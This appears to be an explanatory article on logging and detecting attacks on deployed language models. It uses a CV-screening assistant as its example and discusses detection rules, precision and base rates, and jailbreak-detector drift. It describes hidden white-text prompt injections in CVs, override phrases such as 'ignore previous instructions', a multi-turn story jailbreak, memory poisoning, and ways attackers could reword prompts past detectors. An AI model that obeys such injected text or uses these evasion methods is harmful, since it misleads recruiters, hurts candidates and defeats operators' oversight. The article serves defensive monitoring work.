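# Monitoring and logging deployed language models: detecting attacks and keeping records for regulators

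## What is logged when a language model is deployed

Companies that run large language models (programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) record much of what passes through them: the prompts people type, the model's answers, the requests blocked by a safety check, and the actions the model triggered in other software. Engineers use these records to fix faults, and security teams search them for attacks and misuse. Regulators, courts and outside investigators increasingly want them too, but records kept to catch attackers may not be much help in finding out, a year later, why a particular person never got an interview.

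A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of events in a system, such as a request, an answer or a block. A transcript is the full record of one model run. It contains the prompts, outputs, tool calls and, if the company keeps it, the model's written reasoning.

Suppose a firm builds a hiring assistant that summarises CVs for recruiters. The firm, known as the application operator, rents a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, perhaps through a cloud host such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). A candidate adds a line in tiny white type to their CV, telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. David C uses a similar example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025.

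A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a document or web page. It works because the model receives the operator's instructions and that material as one run of text, with no firm boundary between them. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model break its own rules, for instance to get help with something dangerous. Vendors define these terms differently. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* counts a user's typed attempt to override the developer's instructions as prompt injection, so two companies' tallies of "prompt injection" may not be comparable.

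### From upload to answer

In the first case, the CV contains no attack. The recruiter uploads it as a PDF and asks for a summary. At this point only the operator can record anything, and it can log the time, the recruiter's account and the file. It is best to store the account under a pseudonym and keep the table that links pseudonyms to names separate and better protected. The recruiter is the user, but if the CV did contain an attack, the candidate would have written it, and the candidate never logs in. An operator that records users but not where each document came from would therefore have the wrong person on record.

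The operator's software then extracts the text and pastes it into a prompt template, which contains standing instructions and a gap for the CV. The model company and the cloud host receive the finished prompt but can't tell which version of the template produced it, so the operator has to record that. Where the software also fetches other documents, such as a job description, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording each document's identifier, source and freshness, along with a hash of the passage it supplied. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes completely if one character of the text changes. Extraction also removes the text's colour, so an operator that keeps only the extracted text can't show that a line was hidden by making it white.

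The input check comes next. It is often a classifier, a model that scores a prompt or output for a kind of harm and can block or flag it. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service of this sort that returns a score between 0 and 1 and takes no action. The operator sets the threshold and decides whether to block, retry or pass the case to a person. In AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, one prompt scores 0.6 for jailbreaking and 0.2 for trying to extract the system's instructions. The threshold in the operator's code determines whether this prompt is treated as an attack. Nobody can connect the score to the decision later unless the operator records both.

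The prompt now goes to the model. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models, the operator can switch on invocation logging, which is off by default. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* lists what each log entry contains, including the time, request identifier, model, identity that made the call, input and output, and number of tokens (the word fragments that models process). AWS fills in these fields, and the caller can add labels in an optional field, which is a natural place for the template version. The identity will often be that of the operator's software rather than the recruiter using it. The logging covers only calls through one of Bedrock's entry points, so an operator who has switched it on can still miss traffic.

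The host and the model company also keep records for their own purposes. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the protection of its services requires it. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Some customers avoid this through zero data retention, a contract term under which the model company does not keep their prompts and outputs after processing them. When a request goes through AWS, a cloud host, AWS retains inputs and outputs for some models for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection and, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, does not share them with outside model companies. The company that trained the model may then have no record of the CV. At Microsoft, another host, staff as well as software analyse prompts and answers for signs of misuse.

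A model can also make tool calls, which are requests for the surrounding software to do something, such as look up a vacancy or write a score into the applicant database. The operator's software carries out each call and can record the tool's name, the arguments and the result. If another company runs the tool, that company keeps or discards its copy under its own policy. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls in particular, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and the early attempts may show up as failures.

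Finally, an output check scans the draft answer, perhaps for another candidate's salary or home address, and the recruiter gets the summary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues advise comparing the raw answer with the version the user sees. If the check flagged sensitive text and the two versions barely differ, the redaction is not working. The recruiter's decision to invite or reject the candidate happens outside the model's path, so only the operator or the employer can record it.

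### The entry for a blocked CV

Now send the CV with the hidden line down the same path. The input check scores it at 0.91 against a threshold of 0.70, and the operator's software stops the request before it reaches the model. If the check runs on the operator's own machines, neither the host nor the model company ever receives the CV, and the operator's log holds the only trace of the attempt. An entry for it might look like this (the values are invented):

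- **Time:** 1 December 2026, 09:14:07 UTC
- **Request and document:** r-58213; CV d-20917, from candidate c-0882
- **User:** recruiter u-4471 (pseudonym)
- **Model and prompt template:** summary model, October release; template version 14
- **Input:** hash 9f3c…e1; full text in a restricted store
- **Detector:** hidden-text check, version 3.2
- **Score:** 0.91
- **Threshold:** 0.70
- **Action taken:** blocked before the model call; sent to human review
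- **Reviewer's decision:** real attack (added at 11:40)

The version numbers look like clutter until someone disputes a decision. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, describes an open-source defence for CV screening that labels a document suspicious from 0.30 and malicious from 0.70. Its score starts from the most serious finding and adds a discounted amount for each further one. With two findings of weight $w_1$ and $w_2$, the larger first, the score is

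$$r = w_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_2(1 - w_1).$$

Suppose the detector's weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and a CV scores 0.68, which is too low to be labelled malicious. If an update raises the second weight to 0.6, the score becomes 0.72, and a CV allowed on Monday is blocked on Tuesday. Unless the log records the detector's version, nobody can explain why the same CV was treated differently.

Almost everything in the entry is metadata, meaning data about the exchange, such as the time, the model and the score. Content is the exchange itself, here the text of the CV. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft industry convention for such records, makes the same division. It recommends recording token counts and the name of the model that answered, but operators must opt in to recording prompts, outputs and system instructions, which it warns are likely to contain personal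 data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the example of a travel-booking assistant that works correctly while its logging system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text.

Keeping only the hash of a CV reduces that danger but limits what an investigator can learn. If the candidate later produces the file, the investigator can use the hash to confirm that it is the same one. The investigator cannot use the hash to recover the hidden line or to find a second CV with the same trick in slightly different words.

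### What blocks reveal, and what they leave out

A blocked attack is worth keeping in the log because a series of blocks can reveal intent. Elastic's prebuilt search rule *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected* checks the past hour's logs every ten minutes for repeated high-confidence blocks, which Elastic treats as a sign of persistent misuse or probing. A single block is much weaker evidence, especially in hiring. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1 percent, as containing hidden injections. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, said in Kingery's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (2026) that some applicants may have used templates without knowing that they contained hidden text.

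The stored text of blocked inputs also shows operators techniques they had not thought of. More than 90 percent of the injections in the hireEZ data contained no instruction, only hidden lists of skills, invented experience, or requirements copied word for word from the job advertisement. A filter that searches for "ignore previous instructions" will never find these, and David C warns against relying on such filters even for explicit instructions, because an attacker can always rephrase. A check for invisible text can catch hidden injections with or without instructions.

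An operator that keeps no record of what it blocks cannot notice its false positives. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built two detectors and reviewed by hand 100 of the CVs that only the faster one had flagged. Forty had been flagged wrongly, usually because of decorative text in the background colour, leftover watermark fragments or oddly formatted headers. Barach treats a false positive against a real candidate as a harm in itself.

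People often confuse two measures of a detector's errors. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the detector flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. When attacks are rare, a detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision. If 100 of 10,000 CVs are poisoned, and a detector catches 90 of them and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, then 99 of its 189 alerts are false alarms and its precision is about 48 percent.

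Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran three general-purpose detectors on a set with that mix. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100 poisoned CVs, but its precision was 0.9 percent, which means more than 9,000 false alarms. PromptArmor had a precision of 58.3 percent and raised only about five false alarms, but it caught only seven attacks. PromptGuard caught five. The comparison somewhat favors the researchers' own approach, since the 100 poisoned CVs were ones that both of their detectors had already flagged, but that would hardly explain a gap this large.

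A log that records only blocked attacks omits those that get past the detector. In PromptArmor's result, 93 poisoned CVs went through, and in a working system each would have left an ordinary entry for a completed summary. Such a log can also misrepresent how attackers hide their instructions. Barach's detector caught 94.4 percent of injected CVs in a test on synthetic documents, and every one it missed carried its instruction in visible text. Someone reading only the blocks would have underestimated how often the injected text was visible.

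Missed attacks are hard to count, even when researchers look for them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked 100 of the 61,151 CVs that both their detectors had passed and found no hidden text. With a sample that small, nearly 3 percent of the passed CVs could still contain injections. That would be some 1,800 CVs, about twice as many as the two detectors had flagged in the same batch. To count misses more accurately, an operator has to keep records of requests that passed, including scores below the threshold, and link them to later outcomes. The hireEZ data included no hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live systems, so nobody knows whether any of the 2,030 CVs got its owner an interview.

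### Blocking, later analysis and the audit trail

Real-time blocking has to be fast because the recruiter is waiting. hireEZ uses two detectors in production. The faster one looks for suspicious formatting and sends only the suspicious fragments to a language model. It takes 1.35 seconds and costs a hundredth of a cent per CV, with a precision of 86.1 percent. The slower one compares images of the pages with the extracted text. Its precision is 92.7 percent, but it takes almost 25 seconds and costs over a cent per CV, and it sometimes timed out on very long documents. An operator that needs faster decisions could block with the faster detector and run the slower one overnight on the stored files.

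Later analysis, such as that overnight run, can compare thousands of requests with one another and find attacks that succeeded, because nobody is waiting for the result. It needs the content, so it can cover only the period for which the operator has kept it. An operator that deletes its CVs after 30 days cannot apply a detector written in March to an attack from January. Detection engineering, the work of writing, testing and maintaining the rules and models that turn logs into alerts, depends heavily on later analysis.

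An audit trail is a log organised so that someone else can later reconstruct what happened, in what order and on whose authority. The sample entry falls short because it omits who chose the 0.70 threshold and which reviewer made the decision. The entries for the upload, the block, the review and the recruiter's final choice would also need a shared identifier for an outsider to put them in order. The outsider also needs some reason to believe that nobody has since edited the entries. A tamper-evident record lets a reader detect later changes, for example because the hashes of successive entries are chained together.

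Some people who ask for such a trail will use terms from the EU AI Act. A high-risk AI system is one used in a way, or in a product, for which the Act sets its strictest requirements, including automatic logging. Hiring is such a use. The provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Here, the firm behind the hiring assistant is the provider of the system, and the model company is the provider of the underlying model. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority for non-personal purposes, which here is the employer. Post-market monitoring is the provider's duty to collect and review data on how its system performs once in use. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, so the choice depends on the system's purpose and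 risks. The provider therefore initially decides whether to keep an entry for a CV that the model never read.

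## Detection rules written by application operators

Operators usually search their logs with detection rules, which are saved searches that run on a schedule and raise an alert when log entries match a pattern. They write their own rules or adapt ones that security vendors publish. In October 2025 Splunk, which sells software for storing and searching logs, released eight rules for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. The hiring firm might use Ollama so that CVs never leave its servers.

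One of the eight, Splunk's *Ollama Suspicious Prompt Injection Jailbreak*, is meant to detect jailbreak attempts without examining the prompts. Splunk marks the rule as experimental and ships it disabled. In November 2026, the company announced that it would remove the rule in a coming release.

### Timing the answers

Ollama's server log has one line for each request, from which the rule takes the status code (whether the request succeeded), the response time, the sender's network address, the request method and the path (which of the server's functions the sender called). The line doesn't contain the prompt. Splunk says recent versions of Ollama no longer record prompts and responses, for privacy and security reasons, so an operator that wants them has to log them in its own application.

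Splunk therefore used response time as a stand-in. It hypothesized that jailbreaks tend to be complex, layered prompts, which take the model longer to process. This is partly plausible, since long prompts do take longer to read, and writing detailed instructions takes a model longer than refusing. But a failed jailbreak may be over quickly because it ends in a one-line refusal.

The search keeps requests that took more than 30 seconds, groups them by sender in ten-minute blocks, and raises an alert if a sender has more than 170 in one block. At 30 seconds each, 171 requests take more than 85 minutes to process, so the sender must have eight or nine running at once. Nobody can type requests that fast, so the rule can catch only automated attacks, and it will also flag a good deal of harmless automation. Splunk lists complex questions, long documents, batch jobs and overloaded machines as possible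 false positives. The rule would miss a candidate who added one line of white text to a CV, but the hiring firm could trigger it by summarising a backlog of long CVs overnight.

The code also has problems. According to the description, the rule monitors Ollama's native chat function, but the search looks for a different one that imitates OpenAI's interface. The pattern that extracts the response time accepts "45.2s" but not "1m12s". If the server writes longer times in minutes and seconds, the search misses the slowest requests, which are the most suspicious under the hypothesis. The search also rates an alert "critical" once a sender passes 50 slow requests, but every alert has at least 171, so all of them are rated critical.

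### From test to retirement

Once a rule has a hypothesis, a data source and some logic, its writer should test it on requests already labelled as attacks or harmless traffic. Attacks are fairly easy to label because testers can generate them. Splunk describes a laboratory set-up in which Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, attacks a copy of Llama 3.2 running on Ollama. Splunk also used Promptfoo for the jailbreak rule, and in that data it could distinguish attacks from normal prompts by their response times, though it warned that these vary with the model and the hardware. The rule's page lists two automated tests as failing, without explanation.

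An operator would do better to test on its own set-up. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), part of the American non-profit MITRE, has been preparing scripts for such tests. The scripts replay prompt injections against a company chatbot and let the tester choose the model.

The operator then tunes the rules. Splunk's rules include an empty filter, which the operator can fill with senders to ignore, such as the server that runs the overnight batch. The rule will then miss an attacker who gets into that server. The operator can also change the threshold. Splunk's *Ollama Excessive API Requests*, another of the eight, raises an alert at more than 120 requests in five minutes. Its current version passes its tests, but Splunk now tells operators to adjust that number and to compare each burst with their normal traffic, because they cannot establish malicious intent from access logs.

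If an operator switches on the jailbreak rule with its default settings, it runs once an hour and searches the period from 70 to 10 minutes before each run, so it can't stop an attack in progress. A match adds 20 points to the sender's risk score but does not open a case, so an analyst may not review the match until other rules have raised the score further.

The analyst then has to triage the alert, deciding whether it is real and how urgent it is. The alert gives an address, the number of slow requests, their average and maximum times, the paths and the status codes. The requests could be a jailbreak or a batch of CVs, and these details don't show which. To find out, the analyst has to ask whoever runs the machine, or find the prompts in the application's own log, if it has one.

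Splunk's *What's new* (2026), the release notes of 4 November, explains that Splunk is retiring the rule because long response times "do not reveal prompt content or show that safeguards were bypassed". The replacement is called "Ollama Long-Running Inference Requests", which describes only what the log can show. Splunk is withdrawing three more of the eight on similar grounds. One of them treated errors in loading a model as a sign that an attacker had run code on the server. The same notes give more mundane reasons for retiring rules for ordinary software. One rule was too noisy, two had lost their data source, and one looked for a macOS technique that had not worked for years.

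Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network* (2026) raises an alert when an Ollama server accepts a connection from an outside address. Ollama has no built-in login, so an outside connection is worth investigating whatever the sender intended.

Retiring a rule doesn't correct the alerts it has already generated. A firm that used Splunk's jailbreak rule may have entries labelled "Potential Prompt Injection / Jailbreak", severity critical, for the address of its own batch server. Someone who reads them two years later will need to know why Splunk withdrew the rule. Even then, if the firm didn't keep its own record of the prompts, nobody can find out what the requests contained.

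### Rules that read the prompt

In July 2026 Splunk released a set of detection rules for Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, where an operator can log prompts in full. One of the rules, *AWS Bedrock Claude Possible Prompt Injection*, searches the logged prompts for five groups of phrases. A match in any one of three groups triggers the rule: orders to ignore instructions, well-known jailbreak terms, and requests to reveal the system's instructions. The rule also triggers if a prompt matches both of the other groups, which are persona phrases such as "you are now" and weaker signals such as "you must".

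Suppose the template that the hiring firm pastes into every message begins "You are now screening applicants for a sales job. You must answer in English." The template matches both weaker groups, so the rule flags every CV the firm processes, but it misses a candidate who writes "set aside what you were told".

Splunk expects harmless matches to be common, so it classes the rule as a hunting search, which gives analysts places to start looking but raises no alerts. It advises analysts to check whether the matching phrase came from the user, the standing instructions or a retrieved document, and whether the same person kept trying after a refusal. The rule passes its automated test, but that test uses recorded attacks, so it doesn't measure how often the rule matches harmless text.

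### Endpoint detection for language models

Security teams already do this kind of work on ordinary computers, where it is called endpoint detection and response (EDR). They continuously record activity on laptops and servers, such as which programs start and which files those programs change, and they investigate and contain anything that looks suspicious. Zhang, Wang and colleagues want operators to do the same for applications built on language models.

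This position paper takes 14 categories of threat from a forthcoming Singaporean technical reference and divides them into 43 routes of attack. It lists in detail what to log for these routes across eight stages, from the user's prompt to the delivered answer. It includes no dataset, experiment or measured detection rate.

The paper treats language models differently mainly because ordinary software tends to fail with explicit symptoms, while attacks on a model often depend on context. An EDR tool can recognise a known malicious file by its hash, but a reworded prompt has a new hash and the same effect. An attacker can also spread a request over several turns. In one example, a user proposes a story about an AI without restrictions, asks how a master thief in the story would explain a database attack, and then asks for the thief's script. A rule that scores each prompt alone might pass all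 three. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend logging a safety score for every turn and watching for a decline.

In another example, the attack and the harm happen in different sessions. An attacker plants a false medical record in an assistant's long-term memory. Later, a doctor asks about a dose, and the assistant gives a dangerous answer based on that record. The log of the second session shows a doctor asking an ordinary question. To connect the two sessions, both the security team and an investigator would need logs of who wrote each memory entry and which entries the model used for each answer.

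Tool calls are closer to ordinary software, so the rules for them can be simpler. If an assistant normally sends payments below $1,000, a much larger payment is worth checking, whatever the prompt looked like. A sentence in a field that should contain only "true" or "false" is also worth checking.

Most operators cannot use some of the paper's signals. One requires tracking the model's internal states over a conversation, and a company that rents its model from a provider cannot see those states. The paper acknowledges that rigorous audit logging is infeasible when outsiders can see only a closed model's inputs and outputs, and it asks cloud companies to expose more.

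It also argues against relying on testing before release or on filters. Testers try only the attacks they have thought of, and a filter judges one input or action at a time, so it can miss an attack that spans several stages. This is a good argument for keeping logs that cover the whole application, but it does not show that anyone could search those logs for 43 kinds of attack without getting too many false alarms to handle.

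### The base-rate problem

Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector catches 95 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless requests. That gives 950 true alerts and 9,990 false ones. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $t$ the share of attacks caught and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{950}{950 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.09.$$

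Only about 9 percent of the alerts are real. If each alert takes an analyst five minutes, a day's alerts would occupy about 114 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

Catching all 1,000 attacks would still leave precision at about 9 percent, because most alerts come from the 999,000 harmless requests. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more. At a rate of 0.1 percent, there are 999 false alerts and precision rises to about 49 percent. To reach 90 percent precision, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 9,500 harmless requests.

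Showing that a detector is that good takes a lot of labelled data. A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless requests could still have a false-positive rate as high as 0.3 percent, which would mean a precision of 24 percent on this traffic. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.01 percent, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless requests without a false alarm. The 95 percent detection rate will also fall unless the operator keeps retraining the detector as attackers change their wording.

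Adding detectors makes the problem worse. If an operator built one for each of the 43 routes of attack, and each detector independently flagged 0.1 percent of harmless requests, together they would flag about 4.2 percent of those requests, or about 42,000 a day.

One remedy is to check the alerts again, as hireEZ does by passing suspicious fragments from its faster detector to a language model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend this arrangement to save time, but it can also improve precision. If a second detector also caught 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts, and it checked only the first one's 10,940 alerts, it would pass on about 902 attacks and 100 false alarms, a precision of 90 percent. This again assumes independent errors, which is optimistic, since an oddly worded but harmless prompt may well trigger both detectors.

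Grouping alerts by user can help too. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a harmless user who sends 20 requests would get five or more flags only about once in 700,000 cases, if the errors were independent. But the same harmless text can trigger a flag each time it recurs, so the firm whose template contains "You are now" and "You must" is flagged on all 20 requests.

Anyone who later relies on the log needs it to record what the analyst decided. An operator that reported its raw alerts as attacks would tell a regulator that there were 10,940 attacks on a day when there were 1,000.

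### Shared names for attacks and fields

Splunk labels its rule for Claude prompts "Process Injection", a term from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on computer systems. In ATT&CK, the term means getting another running program to execute the attacker's code, which has very little to do with prompts. An analyst who searched a year of alerts for process injection would find suspicious prompts mixed in with a different kind of intrusion. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October, added techniques focused on AI.

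MITRE also keeps a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, *ATLAS* (2026). Version 2026.07 sorts techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each step, such as reconnaissance or exfiltration (getting data out). Operators can label a log record with the ATLAS identifier for what the attacker seems to have been doing, such as AML.T0051 for prompt injection. Each technique also has a maturity rating, such as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", and a cross-reference to ATT&CK where one exists. Elastic already puts ATLAS labels on its Ollama rule. If other vendors do the same, an operator could count the same technique across their products.

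OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, classifies the weakness in the application, so developers can use its labels to identify what kind of fault to fix. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. Prompt injection is still first, as SC Media reported, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than is safe.

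OWASP's numbering of LLM risks changes between editions, so a label needs its year. Splunk's laboratory rules label floods of resource-intensive queries LLM10:2025 because "unbounded consumption" was tenth on the 2025 list. On the 2026 list it is sixth and improper output handling is tenth, so a record marked only "LLM10" could refer to either risk.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard field names, so that one search can work on records from several products. For instance, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists names for the fields that hold an agent's identifier, name and description, which help when several agents work under one account. The conventions are not yet stable. Greptime (2026), a database company that has traced their history up to version 1.41, found them still in development in May, and OpenTelemetry now keeps them in a separate repository. Version 1.37 renamed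 the field that identifies the model provider. If an operator upgrades its logging but forgets to update a rule that uses the old name, the rule may find nothing, and the operator could wrongly conclude that there were no attacks.

The blocked CV would be missing for another reason. OpenTelemetry defines its basic record as a call to a model, and that CV never reached a model. The firm therefore has to create its own entry for the block.

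## Tracking jailbreak attempts as attacks change

A detector that works in January may miss many attacks by summer, because attackers keep rewording their prompts. The log doesn't show this directly, since the number of blocked prompts falls both when attackers give up and when they find wording that gets through. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector gets worse at catching new attacks and how much retraining can help.

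### Ten months of jailbreaks

The most accurate test would use a model company's own traffic, but privacy restrictions prevented the researchers from using it. They instead built a dataset from public sources, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023.

Most of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers took 76 jailbreaks and their changing vote counts from 188 copies of the site that the Internet Archive had saved over the period. Each is a universal jailbreak, text meant to work with any harmful request placed inside it. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks at random for each day, which produced 3,000 prompts. About half the draws imitated novices, who favour jailbreaks with many votes, and the rest imitated experienced users, who favour those gaining votes fastest.

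Another 900 came from JailbreakHub, a dataset collected from forums such as Reddit and Discord. Only about a third of its distinct "jailbreaks" were universal. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot. The researchers read 1,200 WildChat prompts that had drawn toxic answers from a test model and found 54 more jailbreaks.

They then trained a classifier, built on a small open model from Meta, on the first month of labelled prompts. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

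To keep up with changing attacks, the researchers retrained the detector every week on its own labels. At the end of each week, the current detector labeled that week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and nobody checked the labels. The researchers added these prompts and labels to the earlier data, trained a new detector on the whole set, and used it for the following week. For comparison, they also retrained a detector each week on the correct labels, which an operator could get only by paying people to read every prompt.

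Miss rates are comparable only at the same false-positive rate, since a detector that flagged everything would miss nothing.

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed at 1% false positives | Jailbreaks missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as retraining on correct ones because the jailbreaks changed slowly. A detector trained on data up to April could still detect May's jailbreaks, and retraining on those helped it detect June's. However, the detector needs enough labelled data to start with. With one week of labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5 percent of jailbreaks at a 1 percent false-positive rate, compared with 2.0 percent for one that was never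 retrained. Retraining on only the half of the prompts it was least confident about gave 2.2 percent. These differences are small and come from single runs, and the fixed detector's score was uncertain by two percentage points either way. They suggest that the benefit of retraining can disappear, but they don't establish that retraining does harm.

An operator that copied this method would go through about 50 versions of its detector in a year and have to log which version made each decision.

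### Judging a prompt by its effect

Weekly retraining doesn't help much when an attack is unlike any in the detector's training data. The researchers tested GCG and AutoDAN, two methods that build jailbreaks by automated search and do not appear in the dataset. The retrained detector caught 14 percent of the GCG prompts that got a harmful answer and 10 percent of the AutoDAN prompts that did.

Active monitoring, the other detector in the study, caught 79 and 51 percent. It starts with prompts whose answers an automatic moderation tool has flagged as harmful. A language model separates the wrapper from the request inside it. The system then puts ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, into the same wrapper, sends them to a small test model, and counts the kinds of harm in the answers. If it finds at least five, it labels the wrapper a jailbreak.

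This works because an ordinary harmful request has no wrapper that would get the test model to answer other harmful requests, so the model should refuse most of the new ones. A long story written to extract one particular answer tends to produce that answer every time, which counts as only one kind of harm.

Active monitoring needs no training labels, and it missed 4.1 percent of the successful jailbreaks in the dataset at a 1 percent false-positive rate. It ignores failed jailbreaks, so it caught only 81.5 percent of all attempts. Because it works only after the model gives a harmful answer, and then needs ten more model calls, it is better suited to later analysis than to blocking. The researchers suggest using it to alert analysts to new threats.

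### From the dataset to live traffic

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes two biases that invalidate many published detection results. Researchers sometimes train on samples newer than the ones they test on, and they often test on attacks and harmless traffic in proportions that no real system receives. Piet and colleagues trained on older prompts and tested on newer ones, but about one in six of their prompts is a jailbreak.

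That mix matters for self-training because it affects what share of the jailbreak labels are wrong. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detector would mislabel about 20 of the 19,650 harmless prompts as jailbreaks, too few to matter much beside nearly 3,900 correct labels. If only one live request in a thousand is an attack, as in the base-rate example, about half the prompts labeled as jailbreaks in the next detector's training data would be harmless. The study's results don't show whether self-training would still work with that share of wrong labels.

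The popularity of each jailbreak is also partly simulated, because it is based on website votes, which don't measure actual use. About three quarters of the attacks use one of 76 wrappers, so the detector repeatedly receives text it has already learned. The researchers left out attacks spread over several messages and attacks written for a single purpose, and they assumed that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who did know could gradually change a jailbreak until the detector labelled it harmless, and weekly retraining would pass that mistake on to the next version.

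Two papers from late 2026 address parts of this problem, though neither repeats the ten-month experiment. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal state. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5 percent of a curated set of harmless instructions. One detector, MTK, then flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of prompts from real users, depending on the model.

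Resetting the threshold with real users' prompts brought MTK's false alarms back to about 5 percent, but MTK then missed nearly all attacks from some families. On Llama 3, it caught 0.2 percent of one family. When the researchers added examples of that family to MTK's reference set, it caught every attack in the family, but its average detection rate on the other eleven families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, the same change cut that average from 47.2 to 9.5 percent and also worsened detection of the targeted family. An operator that updates a detector for a new attack should therefore retest it on older ones.

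*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents Persist-3, a detector that looks for new methods of attack in a run of prompts instead of judging each prompt alone. It scores how unusual each prompt is compared with examples of each known method and averages the scores over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm if even the best-fitting method fits badly three times in a row. Persist-3 detected 46 percent of unseen sources of attack, and a variant with a longer memory detected 65 percent. When added to existing defences, the two detectors escalated 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. Like MTK, both need the model's internal state, so a firm that rents its model can't use them. They are also designed for runs made up of attacks, so another detector has to pick those out first.

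### Reading a trend in blocked requests

If an operator blocks 2,000 of 1,000,000 requests in March and 3,000 of 2,000,000 in April, the number of blocks rises by half but the block rate falls by a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.15 percent. The operator could truthfully report either a rise or a fall. The count is more useful for estimating the work of reviewing blocks, and the rate for judging how common they are. But the rate falls whenever a large harmless customer joins, even if every attacker behaves as before.

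Neither figure measures attacks. If $N$ is the number of requests, and $\pi$, $t$ and $f$ are again the share of attacks, the share caught and the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{blocks} = N\,[\,t\pi + f(1-\pi)\,].$$

Suppose there were about 1,050 attacks in March, and the detector caught 95 percent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless requests, producing about 1,000 real blocks and 1,000 false ones. In April, traffic doubled and the false-positive rate stayed the same, so there were about 2,000 false blocks, along with 1,000 real ones. The detector may have again caught 95 percent of 1,050 attacks, which would mean attacks were half as common relative to traffic. Or it may have caught fewer than half of 2,100 attacks, which would mean attacks were as common as before and the detector got worse. To find out which happened, the operator needs evidence about the requests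 the detector let through. It could hand-label those that scored just below the threshold or run active monitoring on the harmful answers.

The operator can also create a trend by accident when it changes its blocking threshold. Suppose it lowered the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 on 1 April. If it logs scores as well as decisions, it can recount April's 3,000 blocks at the old threshold. If 1,400 of them scored below 0.70, the comparable figure for April is 1,600, which is lower than March's.

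A small change in threshold can sharply change how many attacks are detected. When Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK on Llama 2, a threshold change that raised the false-positive rate from 5.4 to 7.6 percent also raised detection of one attack family from 11 to 100 percent. After such a change, an operator's log would show a sudden jump in those attacks even if their actual number had stayed the same.

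A new detector is harder to adjust for, because its scores aren't comparable with the old one's, so the operator has to run old traffic through it. Suppose version 4 replaced version 3 on 1 April, and the operator runs March's stored requests through version 4, which flags 1,200 of them, or 0.12 percent. With version 4 used for both months, the rate rose by a quarter from March to April, rather than falling by a quarter as in the original figures.

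Replay requires the text of both the requests the detector blocked and those it passed. Keeping only a random sample saves storage, but in a sample of 50,000 March requests, version 4 would flag only about 60. The rate would then be uncertain by about a quarter either way, which is as large as the change in question. An operator that deletes prompts quickly can instead run both versions of the detector side by side for a few weeks before switching.

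One busy account can distort the figures too. Suppose 1,500 of April's blocks came from a single customer's script that resends the same prompt after every refusal. Without that account, April would have 1,500 blocks, fewer than March. Measuring the share of active accounts with at least one block keeps one script from dominating the trend. It also helps with a bias that blocking creates, because a person whose prompt is blocked may try five more wordings, while someone who gets through at once leaves no blocks.

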